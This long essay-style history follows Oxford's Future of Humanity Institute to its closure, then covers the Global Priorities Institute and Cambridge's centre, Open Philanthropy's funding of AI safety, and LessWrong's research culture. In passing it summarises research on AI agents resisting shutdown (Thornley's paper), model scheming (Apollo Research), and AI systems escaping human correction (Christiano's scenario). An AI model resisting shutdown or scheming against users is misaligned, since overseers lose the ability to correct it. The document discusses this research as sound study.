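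In the early years, being part of Oxford also influenced what the staff worked on. AI was already among the risks that worried them most, but it became a main research topic only around 2011. Until then, FHI did much of its work on human enhancement, starting with the European Union project. Later it spent several years helping Amlin study whether insurers who rely on the same computer models might all fail together. Sandberg found the work useful but "not a natural fit". Lack of money led to these detours as much as Oxford did, and they had some value, since Bostrom and Sandberg were interested in enhancement.

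Unlike the other drawbacks, the administrative burden grew as FHI got richer. One of its administrators invented a joke unit of work, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into FHI's account within the faculty after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, the researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that he wanted to extend to the whole world, to warn of second waves. A donor offered the money, but the project needed outside software engineers and the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened. A month's delay does much more harm in epidemic forecasting, where it can make a forecast worthless, than in the history of philosophy.

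FHI was short of money for its first decade. Open Philanthropy, which had become its main funder, then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was the biggest in the philosophy faculty's history, and ten times what the Martin school's first round had given FHI over seven years. It let the institute grow to about 40 staff, with a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students. Much of the money was never spent, which Sandberg blames first on the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments and then on its refusal to allow them.

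### The freeze and the closure

In late 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds, with occasional negotiated exceptions. The philosophy blog Daily Nous noted in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* that the faculty never publicly explained why. The faculty seems to have objected to FHI in particular. Pandemic savings are an unlikely reason, because FHI had millions in hand, and the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, was able to bring in a new director from Canada while FHI was still frozen.

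FHI employed its staff on short contracts, so a hiring freeze meant that it would slowly close as contracts ended and people could not be replaced. The AI governance team, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe had started in 2017, had become FHI's largest. It left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and now operates independently as the Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022, FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level, and the institute could no longer update its own website.

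People from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) mostly say that a bureaucracy stifled an institute it didn't understand. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation", and Bostrom told Ough that the faculty had introduced rules "to throw sand into the gears". Bostrom also complains of a "pressure to conform" in *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell.

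Some of those who dealt with the faculty on FHI's behalf remember it differently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for years the institute's administrator, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough collected sound trivial: staff used Gmail instead of the required Outlook, they travelled without risk assessments, and someone bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying. But a faculty that receives such bills every month may reasonably worry about how larger ones are handled. By all accounts Bostrom, who worked at night and hated interruption, spent little time on FHI's relationship with the faculty.

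The most damaging criticism came from a friend, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the programme for young researchers and resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with the staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership. He also wrote that the institute had suffered because Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter then reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom considered it well meant but estimated that it "set us back administratively by about a year". FHI also asked its donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but staff say that this annoyed the university.

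Sandberg concedes a good deal of this. He writes, under the heading "Where we failed", that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, misjudged several messages to other parts of Oxford, and kept the informal habits of a small group after it had grown. So the insiders disagree less about what happened than about whether it was avoidable. Some admirers think a better-behaved institute would have avoided the friction but lost its independence. That may be true of the choice of research topics, but it is hard to see how it applies to risk assessments and SIM cards.

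The quarrels reflected a disagreement over what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The more FHI succeeded by its own standard, with bestsellers and unrestricted grants, the less it needed to meet the faculty's. One insider, quoted on the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, compares Oxford to a coral reef full of crannies where colourful fish can hide. On this view, FHI outgrew its cranny. Bostrom had praised the same hiding places in his poem six years before the closure, when FHI was getting too large for them.

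A scandal then weakened what was left. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic, Émile Torres, had found an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked the bluntness of the sentence and thought it true, and used a racial slur while describing how others would take it. Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology that repudiated it as "disgusting". Many readers thought the apology made matters worse because he left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups and called the question outside his expertise. Torres and others treated both texts as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run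 by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*.

Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contact with his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. The email can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email surfaced. It is harder to say whether it hastened the institute's closure. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him. But the suspension removed the director for seven months when the institute needed someone to negotiate for it, and no other faculty would have found it easy to take FHI that year.

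The senior staff looked for ways out. They considered handing the management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university. The governance team had already shown that leaving could work, and donors would probably have paid for it. But FHI's staff valued the connection with Oxford, and they hesitated to give it up even after three years in which they could hardly hire anyone. Their reluctance may be the clearest evidence of what Oxford's name was worth to them. Bostrom now wishes that he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

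In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the institute closed. One researcher found out in March, when a university IT worker came to take back his computer. Bostrom says the reason he was given was that Oxford lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. In public, the university told Ough that it regularly reviews "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such a review. It also recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Toby Ord, in a eulogy at a pub, called the closure "overdetermined", and the surviving evidence fits that description better than it fits an account that blames any one party.

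### Cambridge, and Oxford's more conventional institute

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began in 2012 with stronger academic protection. Its founders were Huw Price, who held the university's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, whom Price had met in a taxi in Copenhagen. Bostrom had started as a postdoc with a strange subject and had to earn his standing, whereas Rees already had about as much as a British scientist can have, and lent it to the subject from the start. The centre also began inside an interdisciplinary research unit, so it did not have to follow one faculty's practices.

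Sandberg calls the two institutes siblings. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the Cambridge centre's first executive director and for a time kept his job at FHI, commuting between the cities. The centre studies climate, biological and other threats alongside AI. It has produced no book as influential as *Superintelligence*, but it has outlived FHI. Plausible reasons include its eminent founders, a more suitable home within the university, and an administrator who had seen at FHI the harm that neglecting relations with a university could do.

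The Global Priorities Institute, or GPI, is a closer comparison because it belonged to the same Oxford faculty as FHI and later worked in the same building. The philosopher Hilary Greaves led it from the start until 2022, and it studied how to do the most good, with attention to the far future. Its staff wrote for the audience that FHI had tended to ignore. The advisers listed on its *Our team* page include two holders of Oxford's senior chair in moral philosophy, John Broome and Jeff McMahan, the Nobel-winning economist Michael Kremer, and Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of effective altruism. Ough describes GPI as less zany than FHI and "more academically legible".

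Jobs at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also looked like ordinary academic ones. Its *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* advertisement offers experienced postdocs a four-year contract, in partnership with the economics department, at £41,526 to £49,553 a year. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt, who took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves, credits Greaves with building a community of philosophers and economists. A short-term post in Oxford is easier to accept for someone who can return to a university job elsewhere, and the kind of work GPI published helped keep that possible.

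The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists 20 workshops and papers by staff and associates in journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and the *American Economic Review*. The institute's economics trainees went on to MIT, Stanford and Chicago. Some of the papers continued the debate that Bostrom had made respectable, though not all took his side. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), David Thorstad attacks the idea of runaway self-improvement. He argues that good ideas tend to get harder to find, and that a process that depends on many inputs can go no faster than its slowest one. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would probably rise. Elliott Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem", published the same year in the same journal, by contrast gives part of Bostrom's worry a mathematical form. Thornley proves that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often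 try to prevent their off switch from being pressed, or cause it to be, even when this sets back their other aims.

An institute whose members compete for space in general philosophy journals has reason to employ people who will attack its founding assumptions, and referees with no stake in the matter then check their arguments. FHI's history shows this benefit of university membership less clearly. The process also takes a long time. Thorstad's and Thornley's papers appeared ten years after *Superintelligence*. "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Greaves and William MacAskill, circulated as a working paper in 2019 and came out in a book in 2025.

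GPI followed academic convention, publishing in the right journals and choosing the right advisers, but it closed at the end of July 2025 after seven years. FHI had closed fifteen months earlier, after nineteen years. Both institutes depended on Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for GPI's running costs, on top of support in February 2023. GPI gave no reason for the closure in its own history, and no public quarrel with the faculty preceded the decision, so it would be rash to blame either the university or GPI's funding.

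## How did donors turn concern about AI into a research field?

While Open Philanthropy funded much of the work at Oxford's two institutes, it also spent increasing sums on AI safety elsewhere. Its staff set out to help create a research field, and they published their reasons and many of their doubts. Few funders document so well how they came to back an idea they had once turned down.

### How money makes a field

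A concern becomes a research field once people can make a career of studying it. A donor can begin by paying a few salaries, as James Martin did at Oxford. But a small nonprofit can't award doctorates, and colleagues may tell a computer scientist who takes up its questions that this isn't computer science. So donors also fund professors, who can supervise students and whose departments give the subject credibility. Courses and stipends bring in people who would otherwise take ordinary jobs. These people meet one another at conferences, while prizes and calls for proposals give established researchers a reason to try the topic. These methods depend on each other, since few students will start a doctorate in a subject where nobody is hiring.

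Open Philanthropy looked to history to find out whether spending to build a research field works. Muehlhauser (2017), who had left MIRI to work for the funder, chose the cases in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* partly because they resembled AI-risk research as it stood in 2016. His main conclusion was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often worked.

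Bioethics was the case Muehlhauser studied most closely. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the first big bioethics institute, the Hastings Center. The Kennedy Foundation helped pay for the second, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When courts and government commissions needed experts, the theologians and philosophers at these institutes had already studied the questions. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and many taught it from the bioethicists' textbook. Muehlhauser puts the cost at $10–20 million, though he admits that nobody can be sure how the field would have fared without the money.

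The conservative legal movement is the precedent with the clearest lesson about universities. From the 1970s, American foundations paid to spread law and economics, which analyses legal rules by their economic effects and tended to favour free-market conclusions. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran economics seminars for law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one. According to a literature review by the Urban Institute, whose work on the subject Open Philanthropy helped to fund, the John M. Olin Foundation put small programmes into elite universities in the belief that other schools would copy them. Its director called this a "beachhead strategy". Chicago, Yale and Harvard came first, and eight more universities had programmes by 1989. Olin paid for those as well, so they don't show that prestige alone spread the idea.

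Manne failed at the University of Rochester, where the administration was friendly but he couldn't raise the money, and at Emory, where he had Olin's money but not the administration's support. Conservative donors also wasted a good deal of money on regional law firms that dropped their free-market principles whenever local businessmen stood to gain from government help. A critical report in 1980 persuaded several foundations to change course, and they later backed the Federalist Society, a club for conservative law students that became a route to government posts and the Supreme Court. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history of the movement Muehlhauser relied on, calls the foundations' method "spread betting", which Philanthropy Daily summarises as giving small grants to many founders and expecting most to fail.

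Two unsuccessful fields probably seemed closer to Muehlhauser's own experience as a former director of MIRI. Advocates of cryonics, who freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, and of molecular nanotechnology, who want to build machines that assemble objects atom by atom, courted the public before they had done much technical work. They were also rude about scientists in neighbouring fields. Cryobiologists and chemists responded with the kind of boundary-work that Gieryn described. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion in their professional societies and changed the rules to keep new ones out. Muehlhauser stresses that both fields may have stayed small because their central claims are doubtful.

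He also doubts that every success could be repeated. Free-market economists had rich allies because their policies made rich people richer, and AI safety offers donors no such reward. Environmentalism grew through many small donors, which AI safety has never had. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, call AI safety an elite-led project and compare it with the nuclear safety community. Such a field can't do much until a few funders are convinced, but it can then grow quickly.

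### A sceptical funder

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, first heard about AI risk in 2007. A few years later he wrote on the GiveWell blog that the subject deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed it off. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, was a good place to give money. Readers kept asking about it, and he answered them at length on LessWrong in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

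One of Karnofsky's three objections to the institute's ideas concerned its plan to develop a theory of "Friendliness", meaning goals that a superintelligent machine could safely pursue. Even if the institute succeeded, and a hundred brilliant people checked the argument and found no mistake, he still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could test the theory before the world's fate depended on it.

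Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide, while an agent would also act on the result. He argued that programmers could simply leave out the acting and ask a very clever tool to help with the safety problem. His last objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet existed, because he thought other technology would probably change the world first and make any theory of Friendliness irrelevant.

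Karnofsky's tool objection has held up worst. By 2016 he himself thought that newer training methods might make agents easier to build than tools, and companies now sell agents as ordinary products. His complaint about untested theory has held up much better, since much of today's AI safety research consists of experiments on real models.

The rest of the post was about the organisation. Someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, when its budget for the year was $541,080. Karnofsky complained that it published little, that its supporters claimed an unusual grasp of rationality without the achievements to show it, and that it had a "lack of impressive endorsements". He argued that more eminent people should have agreed with the institute if its arguments were as important as it believed and it had made them well. He concluded that donors would help its mission more by withholding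 money than by giving it. Muehlhauser, who was running the institute, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing.

Four years later, Karnofsky explained his change of view in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He recalled that in his early years at GiveWell, the missing endorsements had been the most important thing he knew about MIRI. He assumed that an important subject must have experts, and that their silence meant they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to spell out. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in AI. He found that their colleagues mostly had no counterarguments, and either weren't interested in the subject or didn't want to look unserious by discussing it.

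*Superintelligence* then gave the experts something to respond to. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read didn't persuade him, and none made his own argument about tools. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 convinced him that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

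This is about the best evidence that Oxford's standing influenced funding. Karnofsky heard much the same argument from MIRI, a small nonprofit, and from Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and he began to accept it only after Bostrom's book. He had treated experts' silence as evidence against the idea, and Oxford helped to get them talking, which removed that objection. He therefore wasn't simply deferring to a famous university. It is impossible to say how much Bostrom's clearer writing contributed, and Karnofsky also lists other influences, including better management at MIRI and his own growing respect for effective altruists.

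One man's opinion could matter this much because Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few senior people great influence over its grants. In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority and a larger "bet" that year than the funder's other areas.

### The first open competition

After the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk gave $10 million to its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, which was then staffed only by volunteers. The institute put about $6 million of this into an open call for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", which drew nearly 300 applicants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the round as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

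An Open Philanthropy staff member read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then an adviser and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. They expected more good proposals than the money could fund, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The extra money was partly meant to build goodwill, because a strong researcher whose first proposal on AI safety was turned down might never write another.

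The round paid for 37 projects. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University worked on systems that can cope with unfamiliar situations. Other recipients studied autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on the economy. MIRI got a grant for work on superintelligent systems. Most of the recipients could describe their projects to a head of department without mentioning human extinction, which was a large part of the appeal. For the same reason, the nearly 300 applications don't show how many researchers had become worried about AI risk. Some applicants had surely been doing similar work already and saw a new source of money for it.

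The organisers made beginners' mistakes. They told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and they capped universities' overhead charges at 15% without making clear who should negotiate this. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, perhaps because the grants were too small to justify the work of applying. Deep learning, the method behind almost every important AI system since, was under-represented among the winners.

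The people involved also knew each other well. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Five applicants had ties to FHI, where Beckstead was still an associate. MIRI's new director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell disclosed these ties itself and thought the panel had judged the proposals on quality. In such a small field, it would have been hard to find a knowledgeable judge with no friends among the applicants.

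### Berkeley and MIRI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Russell. Within weeks it announced a one-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI. Russell's centre therefore got a little over twice as much per year. People often cite the two totals to show how much more a professor could raise than an independent institute, but the totals exaggerate the annual difference.

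Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley grant because it hoped a centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it, and would "solidify the place of this work" within AI and machine learning. It also reasoned that new academic centres seemed to be a common part of successful field-building. Russell had a good reputation throughout the AI field, and no mainstream academic of similar seniority seemed as concerned about the risks. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million, spread over ten years, from the Leverhulme Trust, but wouldn't open a centre without substantially more. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

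Open Philanthropy made the Berkeley decision after several conversations with Russell. For MIRI, it examined five pieces of research in detail, with help from four technical advisers and eight outside academics, seven of them professors of computer science. Dewey, who by then worked for the funder, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, and the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions. MIRI got much more scrutiny for a smaller grant. This was understandable, since Russell's peers had been judging his work for decades, while hardly anyone had judged MIRI's. But Russell was asking for money to start something new, and Open Philanthropy largely relied on his standing and past work in AI instead of a detailed review.

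MIRI was then trying to work out mathematically how an ideally reliable reasoner would behave, for example how it should assign probabilities to statements it has no time to prove. The reviewers mostly found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one notable exception. According to one summary, the advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the work was good. MIRI may well have been right, but in that case the reviews were of little use to a funder trying to judge the work.

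Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the money anyway. It thought MIRI had described in depth the problem of giving machines the right values as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention, and had inspired or helped others who did useful work. It also doubted its own verdict, especially because Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Part of the grant was to thank MIRI for the time it had put into the review.

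The funder decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have met most of MIRI's needs, and chose a smaller amount that would accurately signal its attitude. It also believed that the way MIRI talked about the problem had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive, or afraid of being associated with the institute. Muehlhauser described the same danger in his account of cryonics and nanotechnology, published the next year.

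A favourable review from a respected machine-learning researcher largely persuaded Open Philanthropy to increase its support for MIRI. One of the five pieces of research was an unpublished result on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The outside academics never saw it because MIRI had not written it up. In 2017 a researcher whom the field considered outstanding reviewed it very favourably, giving Open Philanthropy the kind of endorsement Karnofsky had asked for in 2012. Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, although most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. It had also made more grants in the area by then, and was less worried that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

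| Grant | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley centre, 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.1 million |
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 over one year | $0.5 million |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1.25 million |
| MIRI, 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $1.3 million |
| MIRI, 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | $3.9 million |
| Berkeley centre, renewal | $11,955,246 over five years | $2.4 million |

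From 2017, MIRI received more per year from Open Philanthropy than Russell's centre did. According to MIRI (2020), the last of its grants in the table, together with what remained of the previous one, would cover about 60% of its budget for two years. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy's view of the basic pros and cons had changed little. Moskovitz and Tuna paid for the whole grant because Open Philanthropy dropped its partnership with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo after prosecutors charged him, as Karnofsky explains in an update to his 2019 announcement. MIRI believed that $1.46 million of the grant had come from Delo.

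MIRI had received about $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy by 2020, including a small 2018 grant for retraining programmers. The Berkeley centre has received about $17.7 million directly over a longer period, including $200,000 for students and postdocs. It has also benefited from grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that hired researchers and supported interns to work with it. The direct totals are similar, although only the centre was part of a university. However, Russell could also apply to DARPA and the National Science Foundation, while Open Philanthropy expected MIRI's work to attract less money from traditional sources. Russell's academic post probably did more to widen his choice of funders than to increase what Open Philanthropy gave him.

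Both were much smaller than another early grant, of $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky later discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether he regretted that grant.

### Finding and training newcomers

Open Philanthropy began paying early on to bring new researchers into AI safety. In 2018 it gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends to programmers who wanted to leave their jobs and study the subject. It later gave about $1 million to ARENA, which teaches engineers practical machine-learning skills. It also supports university student groups, the careers advisers at 80,000 Hours, and MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

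Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a team for recruiting people into the field. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to one of its grantmakers, who posts as Asya. The technical research team gave about as much that year, also more than $150 million. The recruiting team's budget also covers other global catastrophes, though the team now works mostly on AI.

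In 2023 the team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. When listing their top four influences without prompting, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, while 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, 4% named Bostrom's and 3% named FHI. At this stage universities mattered more for the students who met, argued and made friends there than for their professors, and the Federalist Society had recruited in much the same way.

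The survey can't show how many of these people would have joined anyway. The funder was evaluating its own grants, and it didn't survey people who went to the same events but chose other careers. Individual careers do show how the methods combine. In 2015 someone gave a cognitive science student named Marius a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He went on to a doctorate in machine learning, took a small grant to do safety research on the side and joined MATS in early 2023. That year he started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming against their users. It now employs around forty people, according to Manifund, a platform for small grants that was one of its early backers.

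### A billion dollars a year

In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its work on AI and pandemics gives these totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building:

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its main backer, Good Ventures, expected to supply around $1 billion for AI grants in 2026. An outside estimate in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts spending for 2023 at about $46 million, but it may omit some kinds of grant, so the increase from 2023 to 2024 could be smaller than it appears.

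Grants have become larger and much faster. In 2016 the funder consulted a dozen experts before giving MIRI half a million dollars. This year it approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, twelve days after first speaking to him. He plans an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. His medal presumably made the decision easier, as Russell's reputation had. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly because AI is progressing fast and because it wants strong organisations ready before other donors arrive. The obvious drawback is less scrutiny, since a review like the one in 2016 would take longer than many grants now take to approve.

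The three largest recent grants that it names all went to nonprofits outside universities:

- Resolution, a new organisation under the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous methods of alignment, got $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. Of this, $108 million is certain and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs, according to Resolution.
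- Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have bad intentions, got more than $70 million over two years.
- Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, got $68 million over three years. That is more than double what it had received over the previous four.

Resolution's grant is about nine times what the funder has given Russell's centre directly. Coefficient Giving's totals don't separate universities from other recipients, so nobody can use them to calculate the universities' share. Its grants database still includes professors' laboratories, such as $775,000 for one at Berkeley, alongside nonprofits and training courses, but the biggest sums no longer go to universities. Redwood can hire freely and pay market salaries, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing power. FHI struggled to spend its own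 grants at Oxford, so a funder in a hurry would have good reason to prefer an independent organisation.

Individuals get far less money, but sometimes when it is more useful. Manifund gives trusted people in the field a budget to hand out as they see fit, and in 2025 thirteen of them distributed $2 million. In 2023 four of them gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund uses this example in its fundraising and picked its successes in hindsight. Still, Timaeus started with money from a few well-informed people with small budgets, which is how "spread betting" is supposed to work.

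A grantee may also have several backers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders. Resolution has started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder.

Even a billion dollars is small compared with what companies spend on AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made more than $300 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres. That was over $800 for every dollar that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. The ratio exaggerates the gap in research effort, because the companies were mostly buying buildings and chips, and safety research needs far fewer of those. But safety researchers and the companies compete for many of the same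 people and the same computers. Resolution says that its $160 million will put rigorous alignment research on a "(closer to) even footing with the frontier labs".

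## What did LessWrong and its Berkeley circle achieve outside universities?

Much AI safety research has never appeared in a journal. Researchers posted it on LessWrong or on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site that LessWrong's staff opened in 2018, and readers could dispute it the same day. The same circle of writers drew many researchers into the field, and since 2023 a few of the writers have reached a mass audience. Most of these writers held no university post, but many depended on donors.

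### How the forum judges research

LessWrong's moderators reject spam and a growing amount of machine-written text, but otherwise anyone may post. Readers' votes affect how prominently the site displays a post. Readers can cast two votes on a comment, one on whether more people should see it and one on whether they agree with it. The EA Forum, which copied this system from LessWrong, counts only the first vote towards the commenter's score, so readers can reward a good argument even if they reject its conclusion.

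On LessWrong, votes from established users count for more than votes from newcomers. One critic, quoted in Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 fundraising appeal, thinks this encourages groupthink and that independent blogs would serve the community better.

LessWrong commenters publicly do some of the work that referees do at a journal. In 2018 Alex Zhu posted a long set of questions and answers about Paul Christiano's plan to keep powerful AI systems under control by giving their human supervisors AI assistants. Yudkowsky replied. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, wrote that Zhu's post first made him feel he understood the whole plan, and that it probably helped lead him to work on it. A journal would have no obvious place for an outsider's explanation of someone else's unfinished idea.

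The Alignment Forum is much harder to get into. When its staff updated their rules in 2021, only 50 to 100 members could post there directly or promote other people's work from LessWrong. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, even people who do excellent alignment work for a living may not qualify for membership, because several existing members must first be excited about what they have written. Everyone else submits work for review. Staff promise to decide within three days and to give at least a sentence of explanation if they reject a piece. Submissions go up on LessWrong in the meantime and stay there whatever the staff decide.

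The Alignment Forum's founders wanted to improve on journals, but they kept one of the habits that the peer-review experiments had measured, favoring authors who are already known. An administrator, replying to a complaint titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, explained that the staff rarely accept applications and prefer to invite people themselves. In another thread, *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator listed the usual ways in, which included being "someone whose name I recognize" for good work on alignment. Authors' names are visible, so the Matthew effect can operate. But a refusal hurts an author less than it would at a journal, since anyone can still read and answer the piece on LessWrong.

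### Speed, and what came of it

The founders thought a well-designed forum would suit a young field better than journals or conferences because work would be published immediately, many readers could rate it, and people could share it with a link. Daniel Kokotajlo, who tried both routes, got feedback quickly on LessWrong. As a philosophy student at the University of North Carolina, he had limited success getting students and professors to discuss advanced AI. He managed to write academic papers on it, but each took ten times longer to write than a post, then years to publish, and then more years to draw a reply from anyone he didn't already know.

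The forum looks better next to philosophy than it would next to computer science, because machine-learning researchers had already stopped waiting for journals and post their papers online before peer review. Even their conferences feel slow to people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in any other line of work. LessWrong adds a long debate in the comments below a quickly published paper.

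In 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to learn about AI risk from public materials, if they could do it at all. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, estimated in its late 2024 appeal that by 2020 a newcomer could do so in 20 to 30 hours by reading the best posts. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

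Christiano published "What Failure Looks Like", one of his most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum. It describes how a catastrophe could happen without a sudden takeover. People hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, until they can no longer correct those systems.

A more surprising case is the "logit lens", a technique that a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist posted on LessWrong in 2020. A language model works out its next word in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's result becomes text. The logit lens applies the final decoding step to the earlier layers too, showing what the model would have guessed had it stopped there. David Bau, a prominent professor of AI interpretability, has used the post to introduce students to the subject, according to a LessWrong user who watched him do it. The author's lack of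 a real name or affiliation presumably didn't matter because anyone with a model could try the technique and see that it worked, whereas few arguments about the fate of humanity are so easy to check.

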